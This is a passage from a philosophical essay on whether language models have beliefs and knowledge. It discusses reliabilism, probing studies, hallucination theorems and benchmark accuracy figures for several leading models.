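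Shanahan's answer depends on separating the language model from the chatbot built around it. The model only assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and he wrote that such a model doesn't "really" know anything. At most, one might say it knows a fact about words, that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". To show how this differs from knowing a fact about the world, he pointed out that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. He accepted that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, because nobody thinks an encyclopedia knows where Burundi is.

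Shanahan rejected the reply that a model might develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs, simply because such mechanisms help it predict text. The bare model has nothing outside the text to check its words against, so he thought its mechanisms could not be sensitive to whether those words are true. He held that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world.

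The claim about sensitivity to truth goes too far. Most people who write about Rwanda know roughly where it is, so a mechanism that tracks what they write also indirectly tracks the truth. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to argue that because developers trained a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. That inference ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what it can do. Millière has also argued, with Dimitri Mollo, that later training can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because developers reward answers for being factually accurate.

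In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that people misread him. He was asking when "belief" is a suitable word, and he denies ever having meant that models are *just* text predictors and so can't have beliefs. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The word needs fewer caveats as a system gains the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run programs or control a robot.

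Many current systems do several of these things, so they rank high on Shanahan's scale. A system must meet his requirement to have any beliefs at all, but it doesn't have to meet it again for each one. If a model with a search tool qualifies, then its closed-book answer "Vienna" can express a belief, just as a prisoner without books can still have beliefs about Austria. But if the developer permanently removes the tool, the case for calling the answer a belief becomes weaker, even though the same parameters produce it in the same way. It is strange that a tool the model didn't use should make that difference. Shanahan can perhaps accept this, since he thinks that the word "belief" fits some systems better than others and that there is no deeper fact to discover.

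### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

Shanahan took no position on whether a model's words have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they have none:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
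3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret her differently. They extend the point to all words, because any mark or sound could have meant something else, and something has to determine which conventions a speaker is following. In their view, Sita doesn't need to think about conventions. She only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and to have spoken because of one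 of them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise, which is the one that bears on belief. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into fragments that often don't correspond to words, so information about which units carry meaning is lost. Each fragment gets a numerical code, and "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Engineers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and the network has no indication of which kind of data it is processing. Training also rewards only the prediction of fragments. If a model has any beliefs, they conclude, those beliefs are about which fragments tend to occur together. When somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers something about the subway, whereas they say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

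The argument about "bat" is sound only for the first step of processing. Millière and Buckner explain that the network starts with a generic code for each fragment and then adjusts it, layer by layer, to fit the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" can have a very different code in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The claim about memories is also hard to reconcile with the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model's answer changed when researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas. The model seems to have had something that functioned as a memory about Texas.

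Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say that "Texas" is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern of numbers. In a related argument, they imagine a language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If the training text had the same statistical patterns, a model would learn the same parameters from it, so the meanings would make no difference. But the patterns probably could not stay the same, because people mostly write what they believe to be true. If "Vienna" had been the name of a brand of soap, they would have written different sentences with it.

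Other philosophers reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. Her only belief about Peano is false, yet when she repeats it she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy at least implicitly means to use the name as others do. They borrow an example from Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor.

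Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies but deny that a model preserves the meaning of its training text as a copier preserves the meaning of a page. The comparison could explain how a model's words have meaning, but it would not show that the model has beliefs, since photocopiers have none.

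If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people can learn from a chatbot even though it has no knowledge. They compare its output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader gives the output what they call an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats will assume that "bats" refers to the animals, and may learn something from the answer.

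### Instrumental knowledge

A more generous approach starts from what models can do. It credits them with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in having certain abilities, and contrasts this with the "worldly" knowledge of people, who also have a structured picture of how things are. As an account of knowing a particular fact, it can take this form:

1. The system has an instrumental belief that p, meaning an internal state that it uses in carrying out a task as if p were true.
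2. p is true.
3. The belief is justified, because the system reliably succeeds at the task by using states of this kind.

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a rail journey from Prague to the capital of Austria, and it chooses trains to Vienna. The model has an instrumental belief that Vienna is the capital if some internal state leads it to treat Vienna as the destination, even if it has no idea what it is like to arrive there. If its plans of this kind nearly always get people to the right city, the belief is also justified.

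This is a reliabilist account of strong knowledge, although it would still need a clause for Gettier cases. "Justified" means reliably successful, and the model doesn't need reasons. The account differs from Goldman's theory mainly in what the system has to be reliable at. Goldman counted how many of the beliefs a process produces are true, while this account measures success at a task. These are the same if the task is to answer factual questions correctly, but not if the task is to keep users happy, since a system might do that reliably with false beliefs.

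The account also requires much less for a belief than Le Morvan's strong degree of conviction, but it still excludes an encyclopedia, which doesn't carry out tasks. It probably excludes the network server too, because a server delivers a page equally well whether the page is true or false. But it includes the navigation system that took Goldman and Olsson's driver to Larissa. That device uses a stored map to choose turnings, and it gets people to the right place only if the map is correct. So both the device and the driver who listens to it would know the way.

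Some people will accept that result. But if a car's navigator can have instrumental beliefs, saying that a language model has them isn't very informative. The pupil's belief about Vienna differs from the navigator's map mostly in how many things she can do with it. She can use it to answer a quiz, address a letter to the Austrian government or notice a mistake in a film. A language model can use the same fact in many such tasks, so in this respect it is much closer to the pupil. The account can allow for this by treating worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. A system would then develop as detailed a picture of the world as its tasks require, within the limits of its resources.

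### Five definitions and a platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) tried to make the question testable by turning five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could check in a language model. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with each definition, stated in everyday words. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

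| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes it, in a strict sense of "believes" | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
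| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know anything at present. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. More people thought that models could know things in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so many of them seem to doubt language models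 in particular. The groups were small, and with fewer than forty computer scientists, each one's answer moved that group's figures by almost three points. The answers also date from 2024, when models were far less capable.

The first definition is close to Goldman's weak knowledge, but it has a much stricter idea of belief. In the ordinary sense, Fierro and colleagues say, a model believes p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. In the strict sense, three things must be true:

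1. The model believes p in the ordinary sense.
2. It also believes everything that follows logically from p.
3. It believes nothing that implies that p is false.

They based this on Sartwell, who relied on a demanding notion of belief to keep lucky guesses from counting as knowledge. (The survey question left out the requirements about what follows from p, which may have affected the ratings.)

To show how the definitions differ, they asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the strict standard the model didn't believe that they are, and it lacked even true-belief knowledge. But it did have *justified* true belief by the second definition, because when asked to explain step by step, it gave good reasons for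 classing platypuses as mammals. Being justified here means having a rationale, possibly one produced afterwards, and doesn't require reliability.

A justified true belief is a true belief, so for Goldman, anyone who has strong knowledge of something also has weak knowledge of it. Fierro and colleagues get the opposite result only because they use "believes" strictly in one definition and loosely in the other. In the loose sense, Llama-3 believed that platypuses are mammals and had weak knowledge of the fact.

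The strict sense is also too strict for people. Many people who know about platypuses would answer "no" if asked whether mammals lay eggs, because they would take the question to be about mammals in general. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, or else anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem. The predictive definition, which Llama-3 met, is more realistic because it covers only relevant consequences and allows for occasional failures. For example, if a model believes that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, we can reasonably expect it to say that he lives in or near Miami, but not to have worked out everything else that the fact implies.

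### Answers that change with the wording

Many claims about what language models know are doubtful if knowledge requires even moderate consistency. According to Fierro and colleagues, most researchers have counted a model as knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. But a model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A researcher who tried only one of these sentences would conclude either that the model knows the capital or that it has a false belief about it, depending on the sentence. It seems more accurate to say that the model has no settled belief about the German capital.

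Suppose researchers ask a model for 100 capitals, using five different wordings for each. It gets 90 right with the first wording, but only 70 right with all five. If a right answer to the first wording is enough to show a belief, the model has weak knowledge of 90 capitals. If belief requires a right answer to all five wordings, it has weak knowledge of 70. The other 20 answers may not express beliefs, so it would be a mistake to describe them as true beliefs that lack justification, in either sense of the word.

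Rewording a question isn't a sufficient test, though. In a variation on his story about Billy, Le Morvan imagines Billy answers "Vienna" because he thinks Vienna is the capital of every country. Billy would get Austria right however the teacher phrased the question, and she would discover the problem only by asking about another country, such as France. Similarly, researchers need to ask a model questions that should have different answers as well as questions that should have the same one.

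Inconsistent answers do not prove that a model lacks a belief. People sometimes fail to recall a name they know because of how someone asked for it. Psychologists separate competence from performance for this reason, and Millière and Buckner recommend doing the same with language models. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives "Vienna" a high probability may occasionally say something else.

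Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from this. According to Millière and Buckner, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models have internal states that represent the world, but doubt that these are full beliefs, partly because models' answers vary so much with the prompt. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models plainly answer questions, and that nothing can answer a question without having beliefs and intentions. Their argument is hard to apply to the model that gives Berlin as one answer and Hamburg as another, because it is unclear which answer reflects what the model believes.

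### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also examine the internal activity that leads to an answer, usually with a small classifier called a probe. They might record a model's internal activity as it processes sentences they know to be true or false, train the probe on these recordings to tell the two apart, and then try it on new sentences. Millière and Buckner explain that success would show only that the activity carries the information. To show that the model also *uses* the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

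The best-known success of this kind is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that a system trained to predict sequences can represent more than the sequences themselves. But later studies suggested that the model relied on many local rules, some of which conflicted, and had no single consistent representation of the board.

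Probes for truth have done worse. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to recognize true statements and then tested them on the negations of the same statements, where they performed worse than chance. A probe that had really found the model's view of what is true should have coped with the word "not". It may instead have learned to detect something like a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. This shows that those probes failed, but it leaves open whether there was anything for a better one to find. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as belief-like:

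- *Accuracy.* It mostly tracks the truth.
- *Coherence.* It is logically consistent with the model's other belief-like states.
- *Uniformity.* Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on it in producing answers.

They argue that existing methods don't yet meet this standard.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took up the other feature that the server lacks, which is responding to evidence. If P(H) is someone's confidence in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is their confidence once they have evidence E, then the two should be related as follows:

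- P(H | E) > P(H) if E supports H;
- P(H | E) < P(H) if E counts against H;
- P(H | E) = P(H) if E is irrelevant.

In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions in science, trivia and arithmetic, along with various kinds of evidence, and asked them how confident they were. Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. GPT-4o's average on the science questions rose from 92.5 to 98.6 per cent. Irrelevant passages should have made no difference, but they lowered that average from 92.5 to 86.1 per cent. The strangest result was that misleading evidence about arithmetic problems raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 93 per cent, while the share of problems it got right fell from about 8 to 2 per cent.

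That may be a failure to respond to evidence, or GPT-3.5 may have accepted the false information and become confident in a new, wrong answer that fitted it. The models were rating whatever answer they gave, and misleading evidence can change the answer. A gullible person would do the same, and gullible people have beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would have to track a model's confidence in one fixed answer throughout. But Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner also discuss, argue that researchers have no reliable way to measure a model's confidence. A model's reports are partly random, and the probability it assigns to a string of words isn't the same as its confidence in what the words mean.

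In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models understand talk about belief. They gave fifteen models 13,000 questions each. In one example, a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that there was no way to tell. On questions like this, the models were right 92.1 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true and 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. These results don't show that models lack beliefs. Moon's six-month-old, Ned, can presumably believe that a ball is moving without understanding anything about belief. If anything, a model behaves as if it had an opinion of its own when it is asked only what the user believes and its answer depends on whether that belief is true. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better.

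A convincing test for a single fact would combine several of these methods. Researchers would look for an internal state that a probe can read in the same way across the sentence "Vienna is the capital of Austria", a paraphrase, a German translation and a denial. They would change that state to stand for Graz and check whether the model then also addressed letters for the Austrian chancellor to Graz. They would also study the model's mistakes by checking, as Millière and Buckner suggest, whether a wrong answer goes with a wrong internal value and whether correcting the value corrects the answer. If it does, there is reason to think that the model was wrong about the world, as people are when they have a false belief.

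Even if a model passed such a test, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what makes the model's internal state a state about Austria, and Shanahan could ask whether the system can discover that it is wrong. More experiments of this kind won't settle these disagreements, because they are about what a belief is. But the experiments could show that a model has a stable, usable state for one fact and not for another. It might pass on the capital of Austria and fail on the capital of a small province that its training text hardly mentions. Its correct answer about Vienna would then have a good claim to be weak knowledge, while a correct answer about the province would not.

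## Whether training on text reliably produces true beliefs

Suppose a model has a stable, usable belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria. For a reliabilist, whether that belief is justified depends on how it was formed, whether or not the model has reasons for it. To find out if it is justified, we would have to decide which beliefs count as formed in the same way, then check how often they are true.

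### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that there is one. The exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only the types of process it belongs to have success rates, and there are countless such types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is also judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable still. And she is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although she can see through this one because it is a window. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't imply whether Smith's belief is justified. This is the generality problem, which Goldman left open in 1979.

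The same problem arises for a language model. Suppose a model correctly gives 4 May as the birthday of a little-known architect. One newspaper printed the date in an obituary, 200 websites copied the obituary, and all the copies ended up in the training text. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Type of process | Why the answer belongs to it | Answers of this type that are right |
|---|---|---|
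| Predicting text | All of the model's answers do | 70% |
| Recalling often-repeated facts | The date was on 200 web pages | 98% |
| Recalling facts seen once | Only one newspaper reported the date, and the rest are copies | 15% |

Given Goldman's vague threshold, the model's belief is clearly justified if the second type counts, clearly unjustified if the third does, and open to dispute if the first does. The belief and its history are the same in all three cases.

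Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, so we can't pick "recalling often-repeated facts" just because we already think the model knows the birthday. It must give sensible verdicts. And it must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, which rules out types such as "believing on adequate evidence". They consider the prospects "worse than bleak". Everyday categories are too broad, for example, because a hasty glance is enough to see a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves.

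James Beebe proposed a statistical rule that keeps dividing a type as long as the divisions differ in their success rates. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. In the architect's case, we get the second result by dividing "recalling facts seen once" by subject, then by newspaper, then by person, until we reach "giving 4 May as this architect's birthday", which is right every time. By that standard every true belief is reliably produced, and strong knowledge is just weak knowledge with an anti-Gettier condition added.

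Goldman cared about processes because he cared about what causes a belief, which gives some reason to prefer the second row of the table. During training, each copy of the obituary changed the model's parameters a little, while the number of newspapers the copies came from had no effect. But the 200 copies would have taught the model the date just as effectively if the newspaper had misprinted it. Repetition explains why the model remembers what the text says, but whether its belief is likely to be true also depends on how accurate the text is.

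### Buijsman's local range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposed in 2023 that a process has to be reliable only within a local range of similar cases. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the range must also be large enough that success within it is not accidental. Buijsman was writing about people who believe what an AI system tells them, but the proposal can also apply to a model's own beliefs. A program that labels photographs may recognize nearly every bus standing on its wheels and fail with most buses lying on their sides. It is unreliable over all possible pictures, but it would be odd to deny that people can learn from it that an ordinary photograph shows a bus.

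Buijsman limits the range both to similar inputs and to beliefs with similar content. An example in Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) helps show why content matters. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. We can infer very little from that figure about whether the program's rare reports of the disease are correct.

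In the architect's case, we would keep the broad type "predicting text" but count only birthday questions about people the training text covers to a similar extent. If the model answers 170 out of 200 such questions correctly, its local reliability is 85 per cent. Its belief about the architect is then probably justified, regardless of its 70 per cent record on everything else.

Buijsman's proposal still leaves somebody to decide which cases are similar, which is the choice that Conee and Feldman complained about. The architect resembles a minor celebrity if we count web pages, but resembles anyone whose birthday appeared once in a local paper if we count independent sources. The proposal does exclude the most extreme choices, counting everything the model ever writes or counting only the answer in question. It also requires us to fix the range without looking at how well the model does in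 it. On this view, training on text can be reliable for capitals and unreliable for birthdays, so a single reliability figure for the whole model does little to justify any particular belief.

### What a test of 1,000 questions guarantees

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with when success on some examples will carry over to new ones. In the simplest case, the model is already finished, and a tester draws n questions at random from some large population of questions and marks the answers. Let a be the model's accuracy over the whole population and â its accuracy in the test. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

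P(|â − a| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 questions and a margin of five percentage points, the exponent is 2 × 1,000 × 0.05² = 5, so the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than five points is at most 2e^(−5), or about 1.3 per cent. This bound holds regardless of how the model works internally or how large the population is. It suits a reliabilist because it lets us measure a model's reliability without asking whether the model has any reasons for its answers.

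Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if the tester draws the questions at random from the population that matters and nobody has used them to train or choose the model. Strictly, then, a set of test questions can be used only once. If a developer tries 50 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one score is off by more than five points could be as high as 50 × 1.35 per cent, or about 67 per cent. The version with the best score is also especially likely to have a score above its true accuracy. And the guarantee applies only before the tester draws the questions, since any particular draw may be unrepresentative.

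The theory can also provide guarantees based on the training data alone, but only for models with a limited capacity to fit whatever data they receive. Large neural networks have so much capacity that they can fit random noise almost perfectly and then fail on new examples. Useful guarantees for a language model therefore have to come from testing it on questions that were not in its training data.

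Even a test made of fresh questions can give a poor estimate of a model's accuracy for users who ask a different mix of questions. With the invented success rates of 98 per cent for often-repeated facts and 15 per cent for facts seen once, a model's expected score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 15 = 89.7 per cent if 90 per cent of the test questions are about often-repeated facts and the rest are about facts seen once. If 90 per cent of a local historian's questions are about facts seen once, and the rest are about often-repeated facts, the same model's expected accuracy is 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.3 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to accuracy in the population that the tester drew from, so a longer test of the same kind would estimate the 89.7 per cent more precisely but would not measure accuracy on the historian's questions.

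The world can also change after a model is trained. Grote and colleagues note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 stopped being good signs of infection as the virus mutated. A model's beliefs about who governs a country go out of date in the same way. Grote and colleagues say that methods for predicting such shifts can be proven to work only under artificial conditions, so researchers mostly have to rely on trial and error.

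### Facts that appear only once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model will state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

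It may seem strange that facts seen once should matter so much. The explanation is an old idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Turing's estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught at all. The argument about birthdays then runs as follows:

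1. The share of birthdays seen once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about a birthday that the training text never gave.
2. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for those questions the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.
3. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the text, so it will say "I don't know" only about as often as the text does.
4. So it will state false birthdays about as often as questions concern birthdays it has never seen.

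The third step relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for her other forecasts. The theorem needs only a weak form of this, which pretraining tends to produce. In full, it states that with at least 99 per cent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give an answer found nowhere else in training, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays m is 364. With s at 20 per cent and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take away about 0.5 and 1.5 points, which leaves an error rate of at least 18 per cent minus δ.

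The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no rule connects one answer with another. (Kalai and Vempala's first example was a post about somebody's tuna sandwich last Tuesday.)
- The training text contains no errors.
- Later questions come from the same population as the training examples.
- There is only one way to state each fact.

Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the theorem's lower limit where the text contains mistakes or states facts in many ways. But the limit can disappear if the model is badly calibrated. For example, a program that looks up answers in a correct database, and says "I don't know" about everything else, never states a falsehood. The theorem therefore describes a pressure toward error that pretraining creates and later training can counteract.

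The proof published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes an ideal learner that memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and makes all its errors on facts it has never seen. The theorem therefore does not show that models get once-seen facts wrong. A model has at best weak knowledge of facts it has never seen. If it guesses an unseen birthday correctly, which should happen about one time in 365, no reliable process produced the answer and the model has no reason for it.

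A model's answers may not show even weak knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. The model seems to have learned no belief about the date, like a model that names first Berlin and then Hamburg as the German capital, and this would be so even if one of the dates had been correct.

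For facts that appear many times, s is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which counts in favor of the belief about Vienna. But the theorem doesn't rule out errors on such facts. The title of a published article usually appears on several web pages, but models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing such facts.

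Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on very simple models that learned facts about films and chose each item based only on the one before. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training went from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theorem allows false statements to rise only half as fast because calibration also got worse. In further experiments, which included larger language models, they repeated a small part of the training examples, as little as 5 per cent, to make the models overconfident about those examples. This reduced false statements by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy, so a model can evidently be made to state fewer falsehoods without being taught more facts.

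### What repetition does in larger models

Real models memorize imperfectly, so repetition also affects how well they learn facts that are in the text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models whose training data is public, including Pythia-12B. The models answered more accurately about people and things that the training text mentioned more often. Accuracy also rose with how often the text used the particular name in the question, so a model may do worse when asked about a famous person by a less familiar name.

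*NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents that contained the answer to each question and grouped the questions by that count, from 1–5 documents to more than 50. Accuracy generally rose with the number of documents, even when the researchers gave the model a relevant passage to read, so what a model learned in training seems to affect how well it uses a source it is given. These are correlations, and facts that many people write about may be easier to learn for other reasons too.

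The kind of repetition also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models that saw a fact repeated in the same sentence with models that saw it in varied forms, such as paraphrases and question-answer pairs. The models that saw only the same sentence were much worse at applying the fact, combining it with another or reasoning about what would follow if things were different. After training on 200 identical copies of the obituary, a model might complete the sentence about the architect's birth but be unable to work out whether the architect was born in spring. "Recalling often-repeated facts" is therefore still too broad a type, because it covers both recitation and something much more like belief.

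### How often leading models are right

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the 4,326 questions in the SimpleQA test. One question is about the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They reported the share of right answers and a score that subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. The other figures in this table are calculated from those two, so they are approximate.

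| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered | The same, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 63% |

These figures date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. On obscure questions like these, three of the four models were right only slightly more than half the time when they answered. A reliabilist who limited the local range to such questions would have to say that most of their answers were unjustified, including those that happened to be true, because no reliable process produced them. That verdict should not extend to questions about capitals.

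Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score in the first column because it declined a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5 or Grok 4. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 involved the same trade-off.

For the last column, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent of all questions, and its right answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent. The check mostly removes answers that vary from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays, and many of those probably didn't express a learned belief. It doesn't change how training produced the model's beliefs, but for a user, believing only the answers that pass the check is a more reliable type of process than believing all of them.

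Kalai and colleagues think that models guess so often partly because developers choose them by their test scores. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer is worth zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess is worth about −0.99. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for declining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, because GPT-5-mini declined far more often. So some of these systems' unreliability comes from how developers select them rather than from learning from text itself.

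### Whether training favours better sources

The theorem about birthdays assumes that the training text is free of errors, which no real corpus is. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pages that give the architect's birthday say 4 May, 30 per cent say 5 May, and nothing else distinguishes them. If the model gives 4 May a probability of q and 5 May the rest, its average loss on these pages is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

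which is smallest when q = 0.7. The model does best by copying the split. If it always gives its most probable answer it will be right, and if it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But if 60 per cent of the pages have the wrong date, a model that always gives its most probable answer will always be wrong. The calculation depends on how many pages there are for each date and takes no account of how good they are.

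A careful human reader would give more weight to a registry office than to a fan site. A model could learn to do something similar. If the registry's pages usually agree with other pages and the fan site's pages often don't, a model that picks up this difference will be better at predicting the next page. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) investigates this possibility. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is "implicit" here because nobody sets out to train the model to do it. The "may" in the title leaves open how much this happens when a model trains on a large part of the web.

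If a model does filter its sources by reliability, that would help the case that training is a reliable process, even though the model could give no reasons for its preferences. But a model can predict a source well without trusting it. A model that has learned to imitate both an encyclopedia and a hoax site can continue a page from either, so something further has to make it give the encyclopedia's version when a user asks a plain question. Later training seems to provide some of this. Kalai and colleagues report that pretrained models copy errors from their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can easily think of errors like these, but not of an error about the architect's birthday.

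A small amount of false text can therefore matter a great deal on some subjects and hardly at all on others. If 20 pages in a corpus of a billion give the wrong birthday for the architect and five give the right one, the false pages are 0.000002 per cent of the corpus but 80 per cent of the pages that mention the birthday. By contrast, 20 pages that named Graz as the capital of Austria would compete with an enormous number that named Vienna, and with all the other text that implies Vienna is the capital. This calculation assumes an idealized model, but it fits the evidence that models learn rare facts worst. The result is the same whether the false pages are honest mistakes or somebody planted them.

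### When the whole corpus is wrong

If the newspaper misprinted the date and every page in the corpus repeats the mistake, the model resembles Goldman's isolated believer, who trusts astrology because everyone around him does. Without a search tool, the model has no better source to consult, and nothing in its training indicates that this date is less trustworthy than any other.

Goldman considered the astrologer's belief only weakly justified because the astrologer's method is unreliable, but the model's method may be quite good. If newspapers nearly always print birthdays correctly and the model nearly always recalls dates that appear on 200 pages, then a reliable process produced its belief. The belief is false, so it isn't knowledge of any kind, but it can still be strongly justified.

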